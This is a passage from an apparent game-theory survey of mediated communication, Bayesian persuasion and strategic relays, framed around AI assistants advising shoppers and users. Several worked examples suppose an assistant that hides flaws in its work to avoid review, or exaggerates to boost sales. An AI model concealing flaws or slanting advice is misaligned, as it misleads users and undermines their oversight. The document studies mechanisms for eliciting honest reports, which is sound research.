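In a variant of their example, an assistant knows whether a laptop suits designers or gamers. Two designers and one gamer are shopping, and all three see the same message. The laptop costs 1/3 and is worth 1 to a shopper it suits and nothing to one it doesn't. Let μ be the probability the shoppers assign to the laptop suiting gamers, which starts at 1/4. The gamer buys if μ is at least 1/3, and the designers buy if μ is at most 2/3. The assistant therefore makes two sales when μ is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and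 one when it is above 2/3.

Under direct talk, every message the assistant uses must lead to the same expected sales, since otherwise it would always send the better one. At least one message must leave μ at 1/4 or lower, where sales are two, so every message leads to expected sales of two.

The best mediator for the assistant uses a vague message. If the assistant reports that the laptop suits gamers, the mediator says "it could suit either" three times in four and "it suits gamers" otherwise. If the assistant reports that it suits designers, the mediator says "it could suit either" half the time and "it suits designers" the other half. The vague message raises μ to 1/3, so all three shoppers buy. Either report leads to 2.5 sales on average, so the assistant has no reason to lie.

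Announcing that the laptop suits gamers brings the assistant two fewer sales than the vague message does. Without the risk of that announcement, reporting "gamers" would always bring three sales, and the assistant would report it whether or not it was true.

Corrao and Dai reduce the truth-telling constraint to one condition. Let p be the prior probability of a state, μ the receiver's belief in it after a message, and v the sender's payoff from that message. A mediator's rule keeps the sender honest only if v and μ are uncorrelated, or

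E[(μ − p)v] = 0.

If high beliefs tended to go with high payoffs, the sender would always report the state that makes high beliefs more likely. Direct talk must meet the much stricter condition that the sender's payoff v is the same for every message. A sender that can commit faces no such condition.

This means a mediator can't help with the most familiar kind of biased adviser. Suppose an assistant wants to sell as much as possible of one product, which is either good or bad, and the user buys more the more likely it is to be good. Then v always rises with μ, so the two can be uncorrelated only if v never changes. No mediator can get the assistant to reveal anything that affects how much the user buys.

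A mediator can help this kind of sender only if some belief near the prior brings a higher payoff than direct talk, and a more extreme belief in the same direction brings a lower one. The laptop example has both, at μ = 1/3 and μ = 1. If μ started at 0.8, however, direct talk would bring one sale and no belief would bring fewer, so the mediator would have no way to deter lies. If μ started between 1/3 and 2/3, all three shoppers would already be buying, so a mediator could not add sales.

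Each shopper in this example can only buy or not buy, yet the mediator helps. The two-action result doesn't apply because the assistant is talking to three people who respond differently. It also wouldn't apply to a single shopper if the assistant didn't know whether that person was a designer or a gamer. Assistants often don't know users' tastes, so the two-action result probably covers fewer purchases than it first appears to.

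### Why the mediator falls short of commitment

Corrao and Dai also show that a mediator gives such a sender as much as Bayesian persuasion only if direct talk already does. If the sender's payoff varies from message to message under a mediator's rule, a sender with commitment could do better by making each message slightly more likely if its payoff is above average and slightly less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference. Commitment allows this change because payoffs and beliefs are uncorrelated under the mediator's rule, so the average belief stays at the prior. The argument doesn't apply to rules under which the payoff never varies, but direct talk can reproduce those rules.

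In practice, a committed sender is equivalent to a platform that can check the state directly instead of relying on the assistant's report. The result means that if such checking would improve on direct talk, a mediator that can't check always achieves less than the full gain. A mediator that can also impose wasteful costs, depending on what the sender reports, can do better. Liu and Yu (2024) find that once the budget for such costs is big enough, increasing it raises the sender's payoff, unless the mediator and the costs together can do no better than cheap talk.

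All these gains are the sender's. The shoppers' results look quite different (own calculations):

| Arrangement | Expected sales | Shoppers' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 2 | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| Best mediator for the assistant | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Platform that checks the state | 2.75 | 0.83 |

Direct talk has several equilibria that are equally good for the assistant, and the shoppers do better in the one that is best for them than with the mediator. A platform that checks the facts but designs its messages to maximise sales leaves shoppers no better off than they would be with no messages. But if the prior is below 1/6, the mediator that is best for the assistant is also better for the shoppers than any direct-talk equilibrium.

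In some games, a mediator that helps one side also helps the other. Corrao and Dai describe an innovator who offers a firm a bundle of uncertain projects without knowing how good the firm's alternatives are. Under a standard assumption about those alternatives, any mediator that raises the chance of acceptance above what direct talk achieves also raises the firm's expected payoff.

### Whose payoff the mediator maximises

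For the sender, persuasion is always at least as good as mediation, and mediation at least as good as direct talk, because each arrangement can reproduce the outcomes of the next. Salamanca (2021), in *The value of mediated communication*, assumes, like Corrao and Dai, that the mediator works for the sender. An example in the paper's working version (Salamanca Lugo, 2016) shows how much this matters. A financial analyst knows whether the market is good and advises an investor who must choose one of three portfolios. The analyst earns most from Portfolio 2 but also has some interest in giving good advice. The analyst's payoff is listed first.

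| | Portfolio 1 | Portfolio 2 | Portfolio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good market | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |
| Bad market | −1, −3 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the chance of a good market is 1/10, the possible outcomes are as follows (own calculations from the paper's payoffs and formulas):

| Arrangement | Analyst | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| No talk | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Direct talk, full honesty | 0.10 | 0.30 |
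| Direct talk, best for the analyst | 0.17 | 0 |
| Best mediator for the analyst | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Bayesian persuasion | 1.10 | −0.30 |

Full honesty is an equilibrium here because the analyst prefers that the investor choose Portfolio 1 over Portfolio 3 in a good market, and Portfolio 3 over Portfolio 1 in a bad one. The investor then makes the right choice every time, so no mediator could do better for the investor than direct talk. The analyst's best mediator more than triples the analyst's payoff by recommending Portfolio 2 in 9 out of 19 good markets and 4 out of 19 bad markets. It recommends Portfolio 1 in the remaining good markets to deter the analyst from falsely reporting a good market, since the investor might then pick Portfolio 1 in a bad one.

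Salamanca Lugo's opening example, a three-action game due to Forges, shows that the limit on mediators doesn't extend to senders whose ranking of actions depends on the state. In this game, direct talk conveys no information and the sender gets 3. A mediator raises the sender's payoff to 4, the full persuasion payoff, but the receiver gets 4 with or without that mediator. A different mediation rule would give the sender 3.6 and the receiver 4.8 (own calculation). Whether the user benefits can therefore depend entirely on who chooses the rule.

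### How likely the sender is to have something to hide

Mitusch and Strausz (2004), in *Mediation in Situations of Conflict and Limited Commitment*, consider mediation from the receiver's point of view. They were trying to explain cases like Kofi Annan's 1998 trip to Baghdad, which produced a deal that the United States and Iraq had failed to reach directly. In their model, a principal who can't commit in advance needs information from an agent. The information takes one of two values. The agent is willing to report the first honestly, but when the value is the second, it would rather pretend it is the first.

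For example, suppose an assistant has finished a piece of work and the user must decide how much of it to review, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If the work is sound, the user wants to review none of it and the assistant wants a review of 0.1. If the work is flawed, the user wants to review everything and the assistant wants a review of only 0.3. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the actual review and its ideal, so the user reviews a share equal to the probability that the work is flawed. An assistant with flawed work prefers no review, which is 0.3 from its ideal, to a full review, which is 0.7 away. It therefore won't admit a flaw if the user would respond by reviewing everything.

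Applying the formulas of Mitusch and Strausz to this example gives the following losses for the user (own calculations):

| Chance of a flaw | Loss, direct talk | Loss, best mediator | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The mediator works by raising false alarms. When the chance of a flaw is 0.3, it recommends a review of 0.6 whenever the assistant admits a flaw, and also two times in seven when the assistant reports sound work. A user who gets this recommendation thinks the chance of a flaw is 0.6 and follows the recommendation. For an assistant with flawed work, a review of 0.6 is no worse than no review, so the assistant has no reason to hide the flaw.

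Direct talk can produce false alarms only if assistants with sound work sometimes claim to have made mistakes. Those assistants must then be indifferent between no review and the review they get, which limits that review to 0.2. This works only when the probability of a flaw is below 0.2. When it is between 0.2 and 0.6, direct talk conveys nothing, but the mediator still helps.

Mediation also fails when the user's initial suspicion that the work is flawed is 0.6 or higher. Any informative rule must sometimes make the user more suspicious, which leads to a review above 0.6. An assistant with flawed work prefers any smaller review to that, so it always reports that the work is sound. If the mediator costs something to run, it is also not worth using when flaws are very rare.

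The example assumes that both sides want more review when the work is flawed. Mitusch and Strausz show that if flaws made one side want more review and the other want less, communication wouldn't help the principal, even if the principal could commit to its response in advance.

### Several parties that each know something

The results so far apply to one informed sender and one receiver who acts. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies players who each have private information and each choose an action, such as competing firms setting prices. Every firm reports privately to a mediator, which then recommends a price to each. A firm can both lie in its report and ignore the recommendation, so the mediator has to deter the two together.

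Whether a mediator can help depends on how a firm's private information affects what it wants. Preferences have *aligned differences* if the firms that want higher prices for themselves benefit at least as much as others from higher prices charged by rivals. If they benefit less, preferences have *misaligned differences*, and in the model no mediator can convey anything, however the private information is distributed.

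Private information about costs falls into the misaligned case. High-cost firms charge more, but they make little on each extra customer they gain when rivals are expensive. Low-cost firms gain more from high rival prices, so to keep every firm honest, the mediator would have to give them the more expensive rivals. But firms raise their prices when they expect their rivals to, so they would follow the recommendations only if high-cost firms were paired with the more expensive rivals. The mediator can meet both requirements only if reports make no difference.

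Private information about demand is aligned, because a firm facing strong demand wants a higher price and also gains more when rivals charge more. The mediator can then ask each firm whether its demand is above or below a cutoff and, if all report low demand, sometimes tell them so. A firm that reports low demand faces lower rival prices on average, but it also gets useful information about what rivals will do.

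This works only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. For example, suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 4 and sell 1.25 + d − (own price)/2 + (rival's price)/4, where d is the firm's private demand shock and can be as low as 0. Communication is possible only if the average shock is above 1. If the 1.25 rises to 1.5, the average must exceed 2 (own calculation). Stronger demand widens profit margins, which makes every firm more eager to push rivals' prices up. Public announcements never work in this setting because each firm would send the message that raises rivals' prices most.

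When mediation conveys something, every type of firm does at least as well as before. Dai and Merotto cite RealPage, whose software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, as one reason for studying the question. Their model counts only the firms' payoffs. In the demand example, customers lose whenever the firms learn anything (own calculation). The average price doesn't change, but prices follow demand more closely and so are higher when customers most want to buy. With n firms, communication affects customers' expected surplus only through the term −(n/4)(2c + v), where c is the covariance between a firm's price and its demand shock and v is the variance of its price, both of which rise when communication is informative.

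The table lists these cases together with the constant-bias model.

| Situation | Can a mediator help? |
|---|---|
| Constant bias b below 1/2, squared losses | Yes, both sides, except at isolated values such as b = 1/8 |
| Bias grows in a straight line from a state of agreement, all states equally likely | No, direct talk is already best for the user |
| Two actions, and the sender can predict the user's response | No, though an outsider may gain |
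| Good or bad product, and the sender always wants the user to think better of it | No |
| Sender wants the same thing in every state, but stronger beliefs can backfire | Sometimes, though the user may not share the gain |
| Sender may or may not have something to hide | Yes, if the chance of conflict is below a threshold |
| Competing firms with private costs | No |
| Competing firms with private demand | Yes, if the lowest demand is far enough below average, but customers lose |

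## Intermediaries with interests of their own

The mediators discussed so far follow a fixed rule. In practice, the intermediary between an assistant and a user will often be another program with an owner. Suppose a relay receives each of the shopping assistant's messages and controls what the shopper sees. It has access only to what the assistant reported, not to the state. Its owner may be the assistant's developer, the shopper or a third party. The relay is a strategic mediator because it passes on whatever serves its owner best.

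A relay owned by the shopper may stop garbling if it decides case by case. When the assistant's bias is b = 1/4, the best noisy channel turns one "high" message in ten into "low" and cuts the shopper's loss from 0.0833 to 0.0625. The shopper acts on 7/12 after "high" and on 1/4 after "low". But when the relay receives "high", the expected state is 7/12, so passing the message on leads to the right action and changing it to "low" would only do harm, which means the relay never garbles.

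This helps the shopper at first, because the loss falls to 0.0532 (own calculation) as long as the assistant and the shopper behave as before. But once the shopper realises that "low" is now always true, communication breaks down as it does on a channel without noise, and the loss returns to 0.0833. A relay working for the developer wouldn't garble the message either, because when the message is "high", the developer wants an even larger purchase than the shopper does.

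The shopper can avoid this by committing in advance to see only a noisy version of the sender's messages. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) shows that a receiver who makes this commitment in a cheap-talk setting faces the same problem as the designer of a neutral mediator, provided the sender has enough messages to choose from. A user could therefore run the best mediator themselves. But they would have to be unable to look at the original message, and the assistant would have to know that, so a button that reveals the unfiltered answer would undo the benefit.

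### An opposing bias can replace the rule

*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that, whatever the conflict between sender and receiver, some strategic mediator gives the receiver, without any commitment, as high a payoff as the best neutral one. In the standard model, this mediator is biased in the opposite direction from the sender.

Suppose a third party that pays for returns owns the relay, and it wants the shopper to buy 1/6 less than is best for them. The assistant's bias is still 1/4. The following equilibrium comes from formulas that Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, give for two-message equilibria (own calculation):

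1. The assistant says "low" if the state is below 1/6 and "high" otherwise, as it does with the noisy channel.
2. The relay passes on every "low". When it receives "high", it expects a state of 7/12 and would like an action of 7/12 − 1/6 = 5/12. This is halfway between the shopper's two possible actions, 1/4 and 7/12, so the relay is indifferent between the two messages. It changes "high" to "low" one time in ten.
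3. The shopper faces the same error rate as with the noisy channel and responds in the same way, so the assistant has no reason to change its rule either.

The loss is again 1/16, which Goltsman and colleagues show is the lowest any mediator can achieve, but this time the relay has nothing to gain by dropping the garbling.

For b between 1/8 and 1/2, the ideal opposing bias is (1 − 2b)/3, which shrinks as the assistant's bias grows. It is 1/5 at b = 0.2 and 1/15 at b = 0.4. As b approaches 1/2, the shopper's two actions move closer together, so a small bias is enough to leave the relay halfway between them.

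The match can be imperfect. At b = 1/4, the loss is 0.0658 with an opposing bias of 0.2 and 0.0758 with an opposing bias of 0.1. This equilibrium exists only for opposing biases from 1/12 to 1/4 (own calculations).

An indifferent relay has no particular reason to change exactly one message in ten. Ambrus and colleagues answer that nobody needs to randomise if the others are slightly unsure of the relay's bias. A relay always changes "high" to "low" if its bias against buying exceeds a threshold, and never does otherwise. In equilibrium, the threshold is such that the right share of possible relays have a bias above it.

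Ivanov also showed that, without commitment, a relay can't improve on direct talk if it wants exactly what the shopper wants, or if it shares the sender's bias to a lesser degree. A shopper might do better with a relay known to be slightly too thrifty.

*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) describes a different problem with impartial mediators. A mediator can prevent a fight by telling one side that its opponent is determined and that it should make a concession. A mediator who cares only about preventing fights has reason to say this even when it is false, so the parties have little reason to believe it.

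### Intermediaries that may share the sender's bias

A developer's relay would normally be biased in the same direction as the assistant. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012), in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction*, show that such a relay can sometimes improve communication if only the relay knows whether it is biased, and if any bias it has is stronger than the assistant's.

In their model the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Suppose the assistant wants an action 0.6 above the state. If it talks to the shopper directly, it can credibly say only whether the state is 0, and the shopper's loss is 0.5. Suppose instead that it talks through a relay, which is unbiased with probability 0.9 and otherwise wants an action 1 above the state. The assistant reports 0, 1 or "2 or 3". An unbiased relay passes the report on unchanged, and a biased one moves it up a step if it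 can. The shopper responds to the three messages with actions of 0, 0.9 and about 2.43.

In state 0, the assistant wants the shopper to buy 0.6. If it falsely reports 1, the shopper will probably buy 0.9, which is closer to 0.6 than 0 is. But one time in ten, a biased relay will change the report to "2 or 3" and the shopper will buy far too much. The assistant's expected squared error is 0.415 if it lies and 0.333 if it tells the truth, so it reports honestly, and the shopper's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.20 (own calculation from the formulas of Mechtenberg and Münster).

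This equilibrium is fragile because, with these biases, it exists only if the relay is unbiased between about 82 and 93 per cent of the time (own calculation). If biased relays are rarer, the risk of overshooting no longer deters the assistant from lying. If they are more common, "1" becomes such weak evidence that an assistant in state 1 would rather say "2 or 3". If the assistant's own bias exceeds 1, direct talk conveys nothing and this kind of relay doesn't help. A developer's relay might therefore make advice more informative, but in this model only if the advice already carries some information.

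### Chains of intermediaries

A message may pass through several intermediaries, such as a developer's filter, a marketplace and the shopper's own software. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) shows that such a chain can't improve on direct talk if nobody randomises. Each message the assistant sends then leads to one predictable action, so the assistant is in effect choosing the action, as it would in direct talk. The order of the intermediaries doesn't matter, but each must be willing to pass the messages on, so adding them can only rule outcomes out.

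At b = 0.1, direct talk reveals only whether the state is below or above 0.3, and leads to actions of 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. This outcome remains possible through any chain of relays whose biases are all between −1/4 and 1/4 (own calculation). A single relay with a bias of 0.8 would prevent it, because on hearing that the state is low, the relay would want an action of 0.95 and would therefore say "high".

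Ambrus and colleagues show that two such relays can restore the outcome if they work in parallel. The assistant sends the same message to both, and the shopper treats any disagreement as a sign that the state is 0 and buys nothing. Neither relay wants that, so neither changes the message alone. This works only if the relays act separately, because a developer that controlled both could change both messages.

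Chains can beat direct talk only when someone randomises, as the relay does in Ivanov's construction.

### When everyone commits to a policy

Now suppose the developer can publish a disclosure policy for the assistant and users believe the developer will follow it, as in Bayesian persuasion. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022), the sender, here the developer, chooses its policy first. Each intermediary sees the policies chosen before it and then chooses its own, which can only pass on or blur the information it receives.

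A sender never does better with a single intermediary than with direct persuasion, because the sender could produce alone anything the two produce together. But if there is already one intermediary, adding a second may help the sender.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely states and the assistant wants the shopper to be as sure as possible of the true one. The relays' payoffs depend on the shopper's confidence in the likelier state, as follows, and change in a straight line between the columns:

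| Shopper's confidence | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First relay's payoff | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Second relay's payoff | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the first relay is alone, it blurs a full report until the shopper is only 75 per cent sure. A second relay after it would block that message, because it gets 2 from withholding everything and only 1 from passing the message on, and the first relay would then get 0. The first relay therefore blurs the report only to 87.5 per cent, where the second gets 2 either way and lets the message through. The shopper ends up better informed than with one relay, but less well informed than with none (own calculation).

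In *Mediated Persuasion*, Kosenko (2020) studies a case in which the sender and the intermediary choose their policies at the same time, so neither can react to the other. Here too the sender never gains from mediation, but the receiver may. The best intermediary for the receiver wants more disclosure than the sender does, but not full disclosure. An intermediary that wanted full disclosure would pass everything on, and the sender could then choose the same slanted policy it would use with no intermediary. As in Ivanov's model, the shopper does better with a relay that doesn't quite share their aims. Arieli and colleagues note that Kosenko's full analysis covers only two states and two messages.

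### When the assistant chooses the mediator

A developer might let its assistant decide whether to use a mediator, and which one, after the assistant has seen the facts. The choice can then reveal something about the facts.

Consider again the assistant that has finished a piece of work with a 30 per cent chance of a flaw, and that wants a review of 0.1 if the work is sound and 0.3 if it is flawed. The user's best mediator, which sometimes raises false alarms, changes the assistant's own expected loss as follows (own calculations):

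| | No mediator | User's best mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Work is sound | 0.04 | 0.079 |
| Work is flawed | 0 | 0.09 |

Without a mediator, the user reviews 30 per cent of the work, which is what an assistant with flawed work wants. An assistant with sound work also prefers this to risking a false alarm. Both would refuse the mediator, so the user can't infer from a refusal whether the work is flawed.

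If the user treated a refusal to use the mediator as an admission of a flaw and reviewed everything in response, both kinds of assistant would accept the mediator. *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* (Salamanca, 2026) shows that, in this model, such beliefs can support any rule that satisfies the truth-telling and obedience conditions whenever the sender would lie if the mediator revealed everything.

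The user seems to have little reason to hold such a belief, though, because assistants with sound work also gain by refusing. Salamanca therefore applies stricter tests. One of them rejects a rule if another workable rule would be better for the sender in every state, and in this example only silence passes that test (own calculation). A user who wants the mediator would be wise to require it before the assistant starts work.

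*Informed communication equilibrium* (Koessler and Skreta, 2026) gives a general condition for games with finitely many states and actions. A mediated outcome can survive the informed party's choice of mediator if, after an unexpected choice, the others could form a belief under which silence would leave the informed party no better off in any state. The mediator that is best for the informed party on average, before it learns the state, can fail this condition.

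The shopping assistant's noisy channel at b = 1/4 meets the same condition. A shopper who saw an unexpected mediator could conclude that the product was worthless and buy nothing, which would be worse for the assistant in every state (own calculation).

Koessler and Skreta assume that nobody can communicate outside the chosen device. That assumption might hold on a marketplace that controls all messages between buyers and sellers, but not if an assistant can also write to the user in an ordinary chat window.

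A related problem arises when the third party depends on the developer for its income. *Mediation Markets* (Corrao, 2023) studies mediators paid by the informed party and finds that their contracts often reveal more when the mediator, rather than the informed party, has the bargaining power. This suggests a certifier that developers can't do without would disclose more than one that competes for their business.

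### What a user can guarantee

Babbling remains an equilibrium under every mediator, so the gains calculated so far assume that the parties find a better one.

In *Adversarial Elicitation*, Iakovlev (2026) asks how much a receiver can be sure of getting. The receiver can commit to a rule for responding to messages, much as a user might let their own software act on an assistant's reports. The sender cares only about the receiver's action, not about the state.

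In one of his examples, an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The auditor's payoff is the score if the bank is good and 1 minus the score if it is bad. The bank's payoff is the square root of its score. If 40 per cent of banks are good, an auditor with no information gives every bank a score of 0 and gets an average payoff of 0.6.

The best rule under full commitment uses the bank's dislike of risk. A bank that reports being good gets a score of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, and one that reports being bad gets 1/9 for certain. Either report is worth 1/3 to the bank, so it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Truthful reports raise the auditor's payoff to 0.667, but if banks choose their reports at random, the auditor gets between 0.53 and 0.58, less than it would get by ignoring the reports (own calculations). Iakovlev shows that no fully committed rule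 can guarantee more than the payoff without communication.

Partial commitment can do better. In a simpler example, the state is low or high, the sender wants the action to be as high as possible, and the receiver's preferred action rises from 0 to 1 as it becomes more confident that the state is high. An automatic rule responds to the sender's message half the time, choosing 0 for "low" and 1 for "high", and the receiver chooses freely the rest of the time.

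The sender will use both messages only if they are equally attractive. The automatic rule favours "high" by a full point, so the receiver must favour "low" by a full point when it chooses freely. This is possible only if "low" proves that the state is high and "high" proves that it is low. The sender therefore reveals the state by always saying the opposite of the truth.

The automatic half of the decisions is then always wrong. Iakovlev shows that the receiver can make the loss from these errors as small as it likes by automating more decisions and making the rule's two responses more alike. If the rule makes 99 per cent of decisions, its responses need to differ by only 1/99. The sender stays informative because there is still a chance that someone will interpret the message and act on it.

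The guaranteed payoff equals the best payoff under full commitment if there are only two states and only one way of reporting puts the receiver's free choices as far apart as possible. With more states, the guaranteed payoff is usually lower than the full-commitment payoff. In an example with three kinds of insurance customer, the insurer gets 0.21 without communication, can guarantee 0.23 by asking a single yes-or-no question, and could get 0.27 in the best equilibrium under full commitment.

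These guarantees don't cover every form of babbling, because Iakovlev assumes that the sender doesn't always send the same message. In the half-automated example, always saying "high" is also an equilibrium if the receiver would treat an unexpected "low" as proof that the state is low. Iakovlev justifies the assumption with evidence that people tend to avoid such strategies, but an assistant whose training rewards it for recommending every product might not avoid them.

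## Getting the gain without a mediator

Someone has to run a mediator, and both sides have to trust it to follow its rule. The assistant and the user can sometimes get the same gain by talking longer, and a user who can consult several assistants may do better than they would with one assistant and any mediator.

### A second round of talk

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) extend the Crawford–Sobel model to longer conversations in which the user also speaks. The user has no information to offer but is useful because they can help generate a random number.

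The numbers below are for a bias of b = 0.1 and follow from a construction by Krishna and Morgan that Goltsman and colleagues sketch (own calculation).

1. The assistant says whether the state is below or above 0.2. At the same moment, it and the user each name a number from 0 to 8. They add the two numbers and subtract 9 if the total is 9 or more.
2. If the assistant said "below", the user acts on 0.1.
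3. If it said "above" and the result is 3 or less, which happens four times in nine, the conversation stops and the user acts on 0.6.
4. If it said "above" and the result is 4 or more, the assistant says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the user acts on 0.3 or 0.7.

Neither side can rig the lottery. As long as one of them picks at random, every result is equally likely, whatever the other picks.

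When the state is exactly 0.2, the assistant wants an action of 0.3. Saying "below" leads to an action of 0.1, for a squared error of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.3 with probability 5/9 and 0.6 with probability 4/9, so the average squared error is also 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04. Without the risk of 0.6, the assistant would say "above" even when the state was slightly below 0.2.

With two rounds of talk, the user's loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 for one round. This matches the best any mediator can do, and Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds are enough to match it for every bias up to 1/8.

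The assistant must send its first message before it learns the lottery's result, or it would choose the message to suit that result. In an ordinary chat somebody has to write first, so the two would need sealed numbers or a public source of randomness that both trust. The conversation also has to stop when the lottery's result requires it. The user's expected squared error is then 0.053, and one more answer would cut it to 0.023. The assistant would gain just as much on average. But if both expect to continue regardless, the risk that kept the assistant honest disappears. This makes the scheme hard to use when the user can always ask a follow-up question.

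### Where conversation falls short

Above b = 1/8, no conversation with a fixed maximum length matches the best mediator. The lowest possible loss requires that an assistant in state 0 always gets the action it wants, which is b. Goltsman and colleagues prove that, in a finite conversation, the user must then choose b in the states up to 2b and in no others. An assistant just below 2b wants an action of almost 3b, so accepting b leaves it 2b short. It could instead talk as if the state were higher, which would lead to some action between 2b and (1 + 2b)/2. To deter it, the top of that range must be at least 2b too high:

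(1 + 2b)/2 − 3b ≥ 2b,

which holds only if b is at most 1/8.

A noisy channel avoids this problem because a "high" message sometimes arrives as "low", so the user also chooses b in some high states. In a conversation, however, every message reaches the user as the assistant sent it.

For biases between 1/8 and about 0.354, Krishna and Morgan describe a different equilibrium in which the assistant first says whether the state is moderate or extreme. At b = 1/4, where one round of talk conveys nothing, the version that is best for the user works roughly as follows (own calculation). The assistant says "extreme" if the state is below 0.08 or above 0.968, and "moderate" otherwise. After "moderate", the user acts as if the state were 0.52. After "extreme", a joint lottery ends the conversation 55 per cent of the time, in which case the user acts as if the state were 0.31. Otherwise, the assistant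 says whether the state is low or high.

| Bias b | Loss, one round | Loss, two rounds | Loss, best mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |

(Own calculations; the middle column for 0.20 and 0.25 uses the best equilibrium of the moderate-or-extreme kind.)

So the second round gives about half of the mediator's gain at b = 0.2 and two thirds at b = 0.25. When b is above 0.354, Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative equilibrium without a mediator, although a mediator helps up to b = 1/2. They couldn't rule out that a conversation with no fixed limit would do as well as a mediator. Aumann and Hart had shown in 2003 that, in some games, players who talk without a deadline can reach outcomes that they can't reach with one.

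### Repeated advice and quotas

Users often ask the same assistant about many things. *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) studies a sender that repeatedly advises the same receiver and never learns what the receiver did. The receiver can't check any single message but can count how often the sender uses each one. The receiver sets a quota for each message. Once the sender has used up a quota, the receiver treats further uses of that message as if they were a different message with quota left.

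Quotas work surprisingly well against a constant bias. Suppose the user asks about a thousand products whose quality is spread evenly over ten levels, and insists that the assistant give each of the ten ratings a hundred times. The ratings then have the same average as the true qualities, so the average exaggeration is zero. If m is the rating and ω the true quality, the assistant's expected loss is

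E[(m − ω − b)²] = E[(m − ω)²] + b²,

because the term in E[m − ω] vanishes. The assistant can do nothing about b², and the remaining term is smallest when every rating is correct. It therefore does best by being honest, however large b is (own calculation). No mediator comes close to that in a single exchange.

The method depends on the user knowing how quality is distributed. If this year's products are unusually good, the quota forces an honest assistant to call some of them bad. Even when the user is right about the distribution, a particular thousand products will not match it exactly, and some quotas will run out early. Jain shows that in long blocks this affects only a small share of decisions.

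A more serious objection is that, to enforce a quota, the user must sometimes ignore the message received and act as if a different one had been sent. Jain's equilibrium concept allows this because it tolerates small departures from the best response. Jain contrasts this with a 2022 result of Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who use a stricter concept and independent states. They find that a sender who can't get its Bayesian persuasion payoff from a single round of cheap talk can't get it from repetition either. Software that applies the quota automatically would remove the user's temptation to act on the original message.

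Jain's results are mainly about what the sender gains. A sender that wants the same thing in every state can get its full persuasion payoff. In the earlier example, the product suits one user in three and is worth 1 to those users and −1 to the rest. If an assistant that always wants a sale may say "buy" two times in three, it can recommend the product to everyone it suits and half of the rest, and users gain nothing overall. If it may say "buy" only one time in three, it may as well choose the users the product suits, since it gains equally from any sale, and the average user gain is 1/3 (own calculation). The user should therefore set the quota. The one-in-three quota would fail if the assistant earned slightly more from sales to users the product doesn't suit, because it would recommend the product to them instead.

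### Replacing the mediator with a group

Players who can talk among themselves can sometimes carry out a mediator's rule without a mediator, by splitting every piece of information so that no player holds enough of it to learn anything.

Suppose the sender wants to deposit the number 5 with four players. It draws a line with height 5 at position 0 and a random slope, say 3, and tells each player one of the line's heights at positions 1 to 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. A player can't learn anything about the number from one height, because a line through any single point can have any height at 0. Any two honest players can recover the number together.

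The players can also calculate with numbers that none of them knows. If they hold shares of two numbers, each can add its own two shares, and the results are shares of the sum. To run a hidden lottery, each player contributes a random number in shares, and the group adds the numbers this way. With further steps of this kind, the players can apply the mediator's whole rule and send the shares of the recommendation only to the receiver.

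Suppose one of the four lies and reports 20 instead of 14. The other three points still fall on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four, so the group can identify the true number. With only three players, any two points define a line, so nobody can tell which player lied. Geffner and Halpern prove that, in general, a group needs more than 3k members to carry out a mediator's rule in a way that withstands coalitions of up to k players, or more than 4k if messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive.

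An assistant and a user are only two players, and the threshold is four when one player may cheat. There is no one else to hold the hidden lottery. The user receives everything the assistant sends, and both know any random result they generate together. Two uninvolved programs could bring the group to four, but if the assistant's developer also ran one of them, it would control two players, and the group would need seven.

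These thresholds assume players with unlimited computing power. Cryptographic methods for computing jointly on hidden inputs could in principle let an assistant and a user run a garbling rule themselves. The user would then rely on the cryptography instead of a mediator.

### Combining what several advisers know

A user with access to two informed assistants can ask each for a different piece of the answer. In *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, Ambrus and Lu (2013) divide the possible states into many small cells and label each with a pair of messages, one per sender. They choose the labels so that any two cells with the same message from one sender are far apart.

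Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 is divided into a hundred cells, numbered 00 to 99. The first assistant reports the last digit of the cell number. The second adds the two digits and reports the last digit of the sum. For cell 37, they report 7 and 0. Neither message is much use alone, but together they identify the cell. If either assistant lies, the answer moves by at least nine cells, or 0.09. An assistant that wants to move the user's action by less than 0.04 in either direction would rather tell the truth than overshoot by that much (own calculation).

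At a bias of 0.04, the user's loss is 0.0132 with one assistant talking directly and below 0.00001 with two assistants using this scheme. The scheme also tolerates mistakes. Many earlier constructions deterred lies by punishing any disagreement between the senders, which fails if honest senders sometimes disagree by accident. In this scheme, every pair of digits is a possible answer, so there is no disagreement to punish. If each assistant misreads one product in a hundred and reports a random cell's digit instead, the loss rises to about 0.003 (own calculation).

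The biases must be small compared with the range of states. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest bias the scheme can handle with labels of this type is about 0.06, well below the biases at which a mediator would help most (own calculation).

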